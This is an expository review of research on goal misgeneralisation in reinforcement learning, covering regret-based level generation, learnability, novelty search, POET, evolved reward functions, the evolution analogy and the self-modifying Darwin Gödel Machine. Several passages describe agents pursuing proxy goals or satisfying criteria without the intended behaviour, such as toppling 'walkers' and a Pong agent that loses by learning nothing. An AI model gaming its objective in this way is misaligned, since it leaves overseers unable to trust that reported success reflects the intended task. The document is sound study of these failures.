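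Goal misgeneralisation then depends on how common distinguishing levels are in training and deployment. They make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was 0 because the coin was always at the end of the level.

### The two theorems

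Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so both theorems concern policies within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The theorems differ in what the training optimises.

Domain randomisation aims at the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels, $\Lambda^{\text{train}}$. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

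$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

and yet is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than $\beta C$. The proof constructs the policy. On every level it does something optimal for the proxy, and on distinguishing levels it picks a way of doing so that costs more than $C$. In training it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on a share $\alpha$ of levels, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. This proves only that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on what the network learns most easily, which the theorem leaves out.

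The second theorem concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. For any deployment distribution over the same level space, such a policy satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})-\varepsilon$$

The proof uses the theorem's assumption that the policy observes the whole level. A single policy can therefore act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Our policy's regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

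Suppose that 1% of training mazes are distinguishing, that the best return in every maze is 1, and that a corner-seeking mouse never reaches the cheese by accident. Its average return in training is 0.99, which counts as solved with a tolerance of 0.01. In a deployment where every maze is distinguishing, its average return is about 0. Its regret is 1 in distinguishing mazes and 0 in the rest, so a generator that maximises regret would train it only on the distinguishing mazes, where its average return is 0. If the mouse then learned to chase moved cheese but forgot how to reach the corner, regret would rise in the corner mazes and the generator would bring those back.

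The second theorem is nearly a truism, since a policy that does well on every level also does well on any mixture of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every possible distribution must be one of these approximate minimax-regret policies. The important question is whether training can produce such a policy. The two theorems use the same $\varepsilon$, but the second sets a much harder requirement. A mouse within 0.01 of the best average return may fail one maze in a hundred completely, whereas a mouse within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret cannot completely fail any. Minimax regret could look better in the theorems only because the second one assumes that training has done something harder, so the experiments matter more than the theorems.

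### Three small worlds

The three worlds, adapted from earlier experiments by Langosco and colleagues, are 13-by-13 grids. Each free square becomes a wall with 25% probability, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

| World | Task reward for | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reaching the cheese | reaching the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
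| Cheese on a Dish | reaching the cheese | reaching the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | opening a chest, which uses up a key | collecting keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the third world, collecting every key is nearly the right thing to do when keys are scarce. When there are ten keys and only three chests, a mouse that collects them all makes long detours for keys it can never use. The division into two kinds of level is only approximate here, because in some layouts all the keys may lie on the way to the chests.

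The experimenters varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, plus 0 and 1, and tested every trained agent on 256 distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting square, but not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

PLR and ACCEL each ran with two estimates of regret. *Sampled regret* is the highest return the agent has had on a level minus its recent average there, much like MaxMC. *Exact regret* replaces the first term with the true best return. A shortest-path algorithm computes that return in the cheese worlds. In Keys and Chests, a program checks all 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. Nobody could compute the true best return in a realistic environment, so exact regret stands in for a better estimator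 than any now available.

### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Domain randomisation failed in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, but 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and colleagues had found 2% sufficient in CoinRun, so evidently no single percentage makes domain randomisation safe in every environment.

In these failures, the agents pursued the wrong goal. They did well on levels where the intended goal and the wrong one called for the same behavior, and on the test levels they went competently to the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, they carried keys they didn't need.

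Choosing levels by regret helped a good deal. When 1% of levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing levels, PLR and ACCEL both produced agents that went for the cheese, with either estimate of regret. Some combinations of method and estimate also worked with a smaller share. This is because the training batches in almost every case contained a larger share of distinguishing levels than the underlying distribution, as the theory predicts.

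ACCEL with exact regret did best, succeeding in all three worlds at every positive share tested. A run in the cheese worlds makes about 6,100 updates with 256 parallel copies of the environment. If each copy gets one new level per update, random sampling produces about 1.6 million levels, of which only about 16 are distinguishing at the lowest share. ACCEL can succeed with so few because it makes edited copies of them. Once a maze with moved cheese has scored highly, the edits shift its walls and leave the cheese where it is, so one such maze can produce others like it. PLR can only replay levels it has sampled, and PLR with sampled regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods.

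To test whether domain randomisation simply needed more practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended its training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralising. At lower shares, the extra training helped little, and domain randomisation still fell short of what most of the regret-based methods had reached within 200 million steps. Those methods take about twice as long per run because they make extra attempts to score levels, but that is a much smaller increase than the sevenfold extension of training. For this environment at least, the result largely answers the worry that the comparison was between agents with unequal achievements.

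A theory of learning in stages suggests why rarity matters so much. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised Bayesian version of reinforcement learning, in which simple policies with high regret give way to complex policies with low regret. The switch between two policies comes after about $n^*$ attempts, where

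$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

$\delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity, and $\delta G$ is the difference in average regret over the training levels. A corner-seeking policy has extra regret only on distinguishing levels, so $\delta G$ should be roughly proportional to $\alpha$. If the difference in complexity stays the same, making those levels ten times rarer makes $n^*/\log n^*$ ten times larger, and a generator that raises their share makes the switch happen earlier. This dependence on $\alpha$ is an inference from the formula, and Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relation between their idealised learner and ordinary gradient training remains an open question. The inference is consistent with the slow improvement of domain randomisation at 0.1%.

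The network's inductive bias also affects which goal it learns. In Cheese on a Dish, the input repeats the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which biases the network towards the dish. With a single copy of each, all methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust. Extra copies of the dish made domain randomisation much more likely to misgeneralise but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The generator chose distinguishing levels at about the same rate regardless of the number of copies, presumably because regret depends only on what the mouse does.

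#### When no training level is distinguishing

When $\alpha=0$, the original distribution contains no distinguishing levels. If edits also preserve the kind of level, no method has any distinguishing levels to amplify, and they all misgeneralise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried versions of ACCEL with different edits. In one version, each edit ended by placing the cheese at random, or by randomly making either the keys or the chests scarce. With either estimate of regret, this version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralisation, even at $\alpha=0$.

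In another version, an edited level became distinguishing only with probability $\alpha$, so most copies of a useful maze had the cheese back in the corner. This version did worse than the main one, in which copies kept the cheese where it was. A hybrid of the two performed between them. Performance therefore depends both on whether edits can create distinguishing levels and on whether they preserve existing ones.

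The success at $\alpha=0$ is encouraging but slightly less impressive than it sounds, because somebody had to write an edit that moves the cheese. The designer didn't have to know that the mouse would favour the corner, but did have to allow the cheese's position to vary.

#### Keys and Chests with sampled regret

The regret-based approach failed most clearly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than domain randomisation. Neither PLR nor ACCEL raised the share of distinguishing levels there with sampled regret.

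Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace this to the estimate of the best possible return. On a level with only three chests, the mouse is unlikely to do very well by luck, so the highest recorded return stays well below the best possible one. The level then receives a low score even though its true regret is high. Lucky runs are more common on levels with ten chests, so those levels score higher. ACCEL appears to do more damage than PLR because it copies the levels it has scored wrongly.

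For one run of each method in Cheese in the Corner, the experimenters kept the walls fixed and tried the cheese in each of 122 positions. The better methods reached the cheese in more positions, but even where training went well, some agents still missed it in some areas of the maze.

### Why worst-case return is a poor substitute

A generator that minimises return can fail to expose the wrong goal, even though a corner-seeking mouse also gets a very low return in a maze with moved cheese. If the level space contains sealed mazes, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so a corner-seeker maximises worst-case return as well as any other policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can be optimal for that objective even if its return in deployment only matches the best return available in the generator's worst levels.

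They also tested this by replacing estimated regret with negative return in PLR and two versions of ACCEL. For most training distributions in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable, compared with 18% of freshly generated corner mazes. As distinguishing levels became more common, the unsolvable share of the buffer fell to around half, still far above the 7% among freshly generated distinguishing levels. The resulting agents misgeneralised and also performed badly in ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner.

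### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theorem covers any deployment distribution *within the level space*. If every maze the generator can build has the cheese in the corner, a corner-seeking mouse has zero regret on all of them. The theorem holds, but it doesn't cover mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. No score computed on the generator's levels could distinguish the goal of reaching the corner from the goal of reaching the cheese. Training on regret therefore exposes and removes only those goals that lower return somewhere in the level space.

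A second assumption is that the task reward is right even in rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may go wrong in such corner cases, and the consequences could be worse than under random training. Suppose that in one maze in 10,000, a bug rewards the mouse for reaching a marked decoy instead of the cheese. Under domain randomisation, a good cheese-seeker loses only 0.0001 of its average return, so training puts almost no pressure on it to change. Under exact regret, the same agent has a regret of 1 in the mazes with the bug and close to 0 everywhere else, so the generator fills the batch with those mazes. The method amplifies errors in the reward by the same mechanism that amplifies distinguishing levels. This example follows from the definition of regret, not from an experiment, but it shows that the method shifts the burden from choosing levels well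 to specifying the reward correctly, which is a bad trade if nobody has checked how the reward function behaves in unusual levels.

The agent must also observe the level. In the three grid worlds, it sees the whole maze, so the assumption holds. With a partial view, some regret may be impossible to remove, and the guarantee weakens by the gap

$$g(\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})=\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)-\min_{\pi}G(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})$$

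where $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret over $\Lambda$ and $\pi$ ranges over the policies available to an agent with that view. The policy may now fall short in deployment by $\varepsilon+g$. Recall the T-maze, in which the mouse can only guess and its regret is stuck at 1. If the level space includes T-mazes, but deployment consists of fully visible mazes worth 0.9 each, then $g=1-0=1$. The mouse may now lose up to 1 when there was only 0.9 to earn, so it may run to the corner in every visible maze without violating the guarantee. The same T-maze that stalled the learning of skills therefore leaves room for a wrong goal as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues would deal with this.

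Finally, the guarantee depends on how well the generator finds high-regret levels. If, for each policy, it finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the worst case, the guarantee loosens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\eta$. But $\eta$ can be large when the policy pursues a wrong goal. If the mouse runs to the corner and the generator never produces a maze with moved cheese, the worst-case regret is 1 and the generator finds 0, so $\eta=1$ and the guarantee is empty. This happened with $\alpha=0$ and restricted edits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable systems will also make better adversaries, which would improve the method as the danger grows. That seems plausible for the search for levels, but is less clear for the estimate of the best achievable return, which was the weak point in Keys and Chests.

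### What learnability does with a wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that maximising learnability had not been studied in connection with goal misgeneralisation. They thought it might help to the extent that it led to training on distinguishing levels. Whether it would do so can be partly worked out from the definitions. The derivation below assumes a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no discounting, and it is not an experimental result.

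Learnability is zero both in mazes the mouse never solves and in mazes it always solves. If a corner-seeking mouse never reaches cheese that has been moved out of the corner, the maze that exposes its wrong goal gets the same score as a maze with the cheese in the corner, which the mouse always solves.

Sampled regret has the same blind spot. When the reward is 1 or 0, the highest recorded return in a maze is 1 if the mouse has ever reached the cheese there and 0 otherwise. The regret estimate is therefore $1-p$ after the first success and 0 before it.

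| Maze and the mouse's record there | True regret | Learnability | Sampled regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, always reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese moved, never reached | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese moved, reached one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Cheese moved, reached once long ago, never since | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows an advantage of sampled regret. Early in training, the mouse wanders and sometimes reaches the cheese wherever it is. Sampled regret keeps a record of that success for as long as the level stays in the buffer, so the score rises as the mouse learns to go to the corner instead. Learnability uses only the current success rate, so it falls to zero.

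Other estimates share the problem in the second row. MNA is zero on any level the agent has never solved, and PAIRED's estimate is zero if both of its agents run to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate the best return with a separate policy network. This would expose the wrong goal only if that network had not learned the same proxy.

#### A mouse that goes up and left

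Elliott and colleagues observed stages of training that illustrate the problem. They used a grid with no inner walls and trained the mouse with a plain policy-gradient method. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random square in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random. It then moved up and left, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay in that direction. Later still, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

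Suppose levels are chosen by learnability during these stages. In the first, the mouse reaches cheese two squares up and two to the left with probability 6/16, which gives a learnability of 0.23. It never reaches cheese to the right or below, so those mazes have a learnability of zero. The generator would therefore select mazes with the cheese up and to the left, and practice on these would lead to the second stage, where the mouse always reaches cheese that is up and to the left and never reaches any other. Every maze then has a learnability of zero, so the score gives no basis for choosing among them, although true regret would be about 1 in every maze with the cheese to the right or below.

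Real policies are less consistent, which counts in favour of learnability. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained moved on to the third stage, so it presumably reached cheese in the other directions now and then. If it did so 2% of the time, the learnability of those mazes would be 0.02, which is small but higher than the score of any maze the mouse has mastered. SFL, the method of Rutherford and colleagues, ranks levels instead of requiring a minimum score, so these mazes would rank highest once the mouse had mastered everything else.

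Mazes that expose a wrong goal may not score highest on learnability while the mouse is still learning to solve others. A maze that the mouse solves half the time because it is still clumsy has a learnability of 0.25 and a regret of 0.5. A maze that it solves a tenth of the time because it prefers the corner has a learnability of 0.09 and a regret of 0.9. The two scores rank these mazes in opposite orders, and learnability favours practice over correcting the goal. If a generator keeps producing new challenges, there may always be some half-learned mazes, and the correction could be delayed indefinitely.

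Rare successes are also easy to miss. At a success rate of 2%, ten attempts all fail about 82% of the time, and the level then scores zero.

SFL's sampling limits the share of distinguishing levels in training, however good its score is. If 1% of the 5,000 levels it draws are distinguishing, there are about 50 of them, so they can make up at most 5% of the 1,000 it keeps. Half of each training batch comes from new random levels, which lowers the overall share to 3%. Domain randomisation needed about 10% in Cheese in the Corner. PLR can reach a higher share because its buffer accumulates high-scoring levels over the whole run, and SFL could too if it sampled more levels or edited the ones it found. Comparing SFL with PLR without accounting for this would be a weak test of learnability itself.

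#### Detecting a wrong goal and correcting it

A good argument for learnability is that the mouse learns from reward, so if it never reaches the moved cheese, it has nothing to learn from. Regret correctly flags the maze, but a mouse that spends all its time there and always gets zero may be no better off than one in a sealed maze. The factor $p$ in learnability is there to avoid this wasted practice. On this view, nothing can be done about the case in the table's second row anyway.

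The reply is right when the success rate is exactly zero, but much weaker when the rate is small. Suppose 1% of mazes have moved cheese and the mouse reaches it in 1% of its attempts at those mazes. Random training then produces one useful success in 10,000 attempts, while a generator that chose only those mazes would produce one in 100. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded even when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, which suggests that accidental successes were frequent enough to learn from once the generator had concentrated on those levels. Sampled regret also worked in most of the tests in the two cheese worlds, which it couldn't have done if the mouse had never reached moved cheese. Learnability would also have been above zero in such mazes, so it might well have helped.

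Keys and Chests poses a different problem for learnability. The wrong goal there mostly wastes time, and a score that depends only on success or failure cannot reveal a proxy goal that only slows the agent down. If the mouse succeeds by opening every chest it can, then collecting ten keys before opening three chests still counts as success. With $p=1$, learnability is zero, even though a more direct route would have earned more.

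The nearest experimental evidence concerns skill. SFL fell well behind the best methods in the key-and-door mazes of Mead and colleagues, who suggest that learnability may be insufficient there because it depends only on how an attempt ended. A success rate of zero would be a different explanation, though both could apply. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the problem of zero success directly, noting that learnability ignores difficult but feasible settings in which the agent does not yet succeed. The paper trains a classifier to predict which settings are feasible. That information is missing in the second row of the table, where a generator needs a signal that some mouse could reach the cheese even though this one never has.

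A direct test would be fairly easy, since the cheese worlds already exist and a run takes an hour or two. It would replace regret with the learnability score $p(1-p)$ in the same PLR buffer, vary the share of distinguishing levels, and record how often the mouse reaches moved cheese as its preference for the corner forms. If the derivation is right, learnability should do nearly as well as sampled regret while accidental successes are common and fall behind once they become rare, especially when many other mazes are still half-learned.

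## Novelty and fitness as criteria for selecting agents

Training can correct a mouse that runs to the wrong corner, or it can discard that mouse and copy a better one. The second approach needs a population of agents and a selection criterion such as fitness or novelty. Regret and learnability affected the mouse by changing its mazes, whereas a selection criterion scores each agent's behaviour as a whole to determine which agents have descendants.

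### How selection spreads a trait

Evolutionary algorithms vary the agents, usually by making small random changes to their weights. They then score the resulting agents and copy the best into the next generation. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes a general scheme in which these steps form the outer loop and an agent acting in its environment forms the inner loop.

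Methods differ in what a new agent inherits. In the type that Bai and colleagues call Darwinian, it starts from random weights and inherits only settings such as the learning rate. In the Lamarckian type, it inherits the weights too. Population-based training is Lamarckian because the worse of two agents copies the weights and settings of the better one, then adds noise to the settings. Any goal the better agent has acquired is copied along with its skills.

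Suppose that agents leave copies in proportion to their score $S$. Let $z$ be 1 for a mouse that heads for the corner and 0 for any other mouse. Before any new variation, copying changes the average of $z$ by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,z)}{\bar S}$$

where $\bar S$ is the average score. This is a simple form of an equation due to the geneticist George Price. Corner-seeking spreads if corner-seekers score above average, for whatever reason. If the cheese is always in the corner, and the population consists of equally skilled corner-seekers and cheese-seekers, the covariance is zero and chance decides which kind takes over.

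### Novelty search

A fitness score usually measures progress on the task, and selecting for that progress can leave a search stuck. Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* with a simulated robot in a maze. A robot's fitness was a constant minus its distance from the goal when time ran out. Both mazes they used had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored better than a robot partway along the correct route.

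Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and scores each robot by how far its behaviour is from what others have done. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) writes the score of an agent $x$ as

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}\big(\varphi(x),\varphi(v_i)\big)$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is a description of the agent's behaviour and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the $k$ agents whose behaviour is most similar. These neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier agents that were highly novel when they first appeared. In the maze, $\varphi(x)$ was just the robot's final position. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which reused this setup, gives $k$ as 15.

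Lehman and Stanley compared the two scores using the same evolutionary algorithm, which starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. They also tried selecting robots at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
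| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, and fitness-based search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random.

The last row shows the limits of novelty search. Without the outer walls, a robot could reach a new place by heading in a slightly different direction, which required no skill at navigating the maze. In the closed maze, robots soon reached the easy places, and after that they had to get past walls to reach new ones.

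The result also depended on how the designers described behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described it by the robot's fitness instead of its final position, so that all points at the same distance from the goal counted as the same behaviour, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded in the hard maze. They had chosen final position because the task was to reach a place. Novelty search has no explicit objective, but designers use some knowledge of the task when they choose the behaviour description $\varphi$.

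### Why the survivors need not seek novelty

The maze robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show the direction of the goal. None of them shows where earlier robots ended up, which is recorded in an archive that exists only in the program that assigns the scores.

Suppose the first robot to reach a distant room ends up 30 units from each of its 15 nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 30. Later, 15 other robots stop within one unit of the same spot. An exact copy of the first robot, taking the same route, would now score at most 1. Novelty therefore depends on both the agent and an archive it never sees, and no fixed way of moving through the maze can remain novel for long. The population keeps changing, though any one robot in it may do something as simple as following the left-hand wall.

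Price's equation implies that a disposition to look for unfamiliar places would spread only if it led to new final positions more often than other dispositions did. It had little chance to do so in the original setup, because only the final position counted and a robot gained nothing by visiting many places on the way.

It is hard to say what goal the successful robots acquired. Whether selected for novelty or fitness, they typically went straight through the maze. The maze's goal stayed in one place, so a robot that had learned to go to it would behave the same as one that had learned a fixed route. To tell these apart, someone would have to move the goal, as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

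Selection for novelty may favour something more like novelty-seeking in a whole lineage. If small changes to a parent's weights produce offspring that behave in varied ways, more of those offspring will be novel and have offspring of their own. Biologists call this capacity for useful variation evolvability, and *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* claims in its title that novelty search is bound to produce it. But a highly evolvable robot may still do the same thing every time it runs.

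#### Novelty as a reward

Novelty affects training differently if the agent receives it as a reward while it learns. Suppose the mouse earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters a square for the first time in an episode. Novelty is then the task reward $R$ in the gradient formula, and training strengthens whatever took the mouse into unvisited squares. If the mouse can remember where it has been, it earns more across varied mazes by following the rule "go where I have not been yet" than by following any fixed route. Exploration can then become a lasting disposition that carries over to mazes the mouse has never seen.

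This depends on when a square counts as new. If a square gives a reward only once during all of training, the mouse learns to go there just as the reward disappears. It may explore widely during training without acquiring a general habit of exploring. Lehman and Stanley relate novelty search to earlier research on rewards for curiosity, but note that novelty search operates on an evolutionary timescale.

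### POET

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer; Wang et al., 2019) selects both levels and agents. It maintains a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a simulated walking robot that trains on it. It periodically creates new courses by randomly changing existing ones. A new course can join the population only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and POET favors courses unlike those it has already produced. It also tests robots on each other's courses. If a robot from another course does better than the one training there, a copy of the better robot replaces it.

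In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) describe this family of algorithms as giving the environment its own genome alongside the agent's. They also discuss minimal criteria, which are pass-or-fail tests that give no credit for exceeding the threshold. POET applies such a test to courses by limiting their difficulty.

POET selects courses for novelty and robots for return. A robot keeps its place by walking better than its rivals, and being on an unusual course doesn't help it do so. Novelty is therefore a generator score, like regret in UED, and influences the robot only through the ground it has to cross. A robot that takes over another's course brings habits from the courses it and its ancestors trained on, which the robot it replaces may never have seen.

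### Evolving the agent's reward

Selecting for fitness favours anything that scores well, whether or not it does what the designer intended. This risk is easy to miss because fitness looks safer than novelty, since the designer chooses it to measure something useful. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes Karl Sims's attempts to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Sims rewarded forward motion, and evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that toppled or somersaulted forwards. These creatures met the criterion without walking, and nothing suggests that they had the goal of moving forwards.

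Selection can also act on the reward from which an agent learns. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function for a learning agent $A$ as

$$r_A^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_A}\ \mathbb E_{E}\big[F(h_{A,r,E})\big]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h_{A,r,E}$ is everything that happens while $A$ learns in $E$ with reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The agent is trained on $r$ and never receives $F$.

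#### The hungry-thirsty experiment

In their first experiment, an agent lived in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The locations varied between lifetimes, so each agent had to learn them. Each time step without hunger added 1 to the agent's fitness, and eating removed hunger for one step. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

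Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning one value to each combination of hunger and thirst. Their search was exhaustive rather than evolutionary, but it had the same objective. The agents learned over a lifetime of 75,000 steps using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each action in each state. The table shows the best reward function.

| State | Fitness gained per step | Best reward |
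|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows, where both states are worth nothing in fitness but the best reward function penalises thirst by an extra 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty, but a large penalty made the agent drink so often that it did not eat enough.

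The penalty for thirst probably makes up for the learner's limits. Given enough experience, Q-learning finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so rewarding only food should eventually teach an agent to drink as well. But the agent has to learn that drinking, which earns no reward itself, makes later meals possible. Penalising thirst gives it that information immediately. Singh and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the reward adapts to both the environments and the structure of the agent.

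Selection for fitness can therefore choose a reward that makes an agent value something that doesn't directly contribute to fitness. In a world with water but no food, this reward would still train an agent to drink, whereas a reward only for being free of hunger would not.

#### Opening empty boxes

In a second, similar experiment, the agent could open two boxes and had one time step to eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed one (−0.05). Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half and began eating at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward started learning to open boxes for food only at that point.

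Here selection produced playful, exploratory behaviour by finding a reward that reinforced handling boxes during the agent's own learning. Novelty search does not find such a reward. The agents would presumably have kept opening boxes for some time even if the food had never come.

#### Selecting for losing

Selection can also succeed without producing any relevant goal. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) searched for reward signals for the video game Pong. Each signal assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to the ball being in each of three regions of the screen, so there were eight possible signals. They selected separately for winning points, losing points and keeping the ball in play.

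When reward signals were selected for making the agent lose at Pong, the surviving signal was 0 everywhere. An agent with this reward learned nothing, and an agent that cannot play Pong loses almost every point, so it met the criterion very well without trying to lose. When the criterion was keeping the ball in play, the surviving signal rewarded the agent while the ball was between the paddles, but also when the ball passed the opponent's paddle, which ends the rally. The search was small and chance broke ties, so the exact winners may not mean much, but the losing agent is still a clear example of meeting a criterion through lack of skill.

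### The argument from human evolution

Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans mostly pursue other things, such as food, sex, company and status. Pursuing these tended to lead to more descendants in ancestral conditions, but people now use contraception and eat sweets that do them no good. Some people conclude from this that a process can select very strongly for one thing and produce agents that want another, and that training an AI system might do the same.

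Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the mechanism as two loops. Evolution slowly adjusts an animal's internal reward function, and learning quickly adjusts its behaviour to earn that reward. The reward gradually comes to match fitness, but the environment also changes, partly because other animals are evolving and learning, so the mismatch can grow again. Hamidi and Deacon make a similar distinction. In their account, replication operates as a goal across generations, while within its lifetime an organism regulates variables such as temperature and acidity, often by keeping them within safe limits instead of maximising anything.

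In the hungry-thirsty experiment, the best reward differed from fitness even in the environments for which the experimenters selected it, so a gap between the two can exist without any change in the environment. But the reward still served fitness there, and the argument is worrying mainly because such a reward can fail to serve fitness in other environments.

#### The objection

The best-known critic of such analogies is Quintin Pope. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he rejects an evolutionary argument that AI systems could undergo a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in capabilities. According to this argument, evolution built a much faster learner, the human brain, whose abilities then far outgrew anything evolution had put there directly, and gradient training could do the same.

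Pope replies that evolution had a handicap that gradient training lacks. What animals learn during their lives is lost when they die, except for what they pass on by teaching and imitation, and selection only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. In gradient training, the weights keep what the network has learned from one update to the next.

That essay is about capabilities, so applying the objection to goals takes a further step. In a separate comment, Pope calls evolution analogies bad in general and says that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation does. The distinction concerns the optimiser's access to the system, and it holds even if nobody understands how the system works. Gradient descent uses the network's internal connections to calculate how each weight should change, while natural selection acts only on how whole organisms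 fare. A trainer can also choose the data. A trainer who suspects that the mouse prefers the corner can move the cheese, whereas evolution could not prepare humans for contraception.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution useless as evidence about everything else. If it did, he says, we would have to throw out most arguments from comparable cases. The reply in the comments is that two situations can look alike but have such different causes that one teaches us nothing about the other.

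Pope seems right that we can learn little from human evolution about how large the gap between what is rewarded and what the agent pursues will be in a network trained by gradients. But we no longer need the analogy to show that selecting or rewarding one thing can produce an agent that pursues another, because experiments in CoinRun showed this with gradient training and a correct reward.

The objection also applies to some open-ended training methods more than others. Novelty search is black-box selection, so it lacks the advantage that Pope attributes to gradients. Population-based training passes on learned weights, so it avoids the handicap he describes, although it still chooses between agents by their scores alone. When a program generates the levels, the designer no longer chooses most of the data directly. The mouse will see levels with moved cheese only if the generator can produce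 them and something leads it to do so.

Abrantes and colleagues show in a simulation that a designer, unlike evolution, can define a fixed reward for survival and reproduction, so that learning itself pushes behaviour towards greater fitness. This reduces the mismatch between reward and fitness as far as possible, but it does not guarantee that the trained agent will pursue that reward in new situations.

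### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies selection to coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. The system starts with one agent, which edits its own code to produce a modified version of itself. The system then tests each change on programming problems. The Gödel machine it is named after is a theoretical program that would instead rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

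One iteration goes as follows.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

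An agent with a low score can therefore stay in the archive and have offspring. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. As in novelty search, an unpromising variant can lead to a better one, but here the score still influences which agents reproduce.

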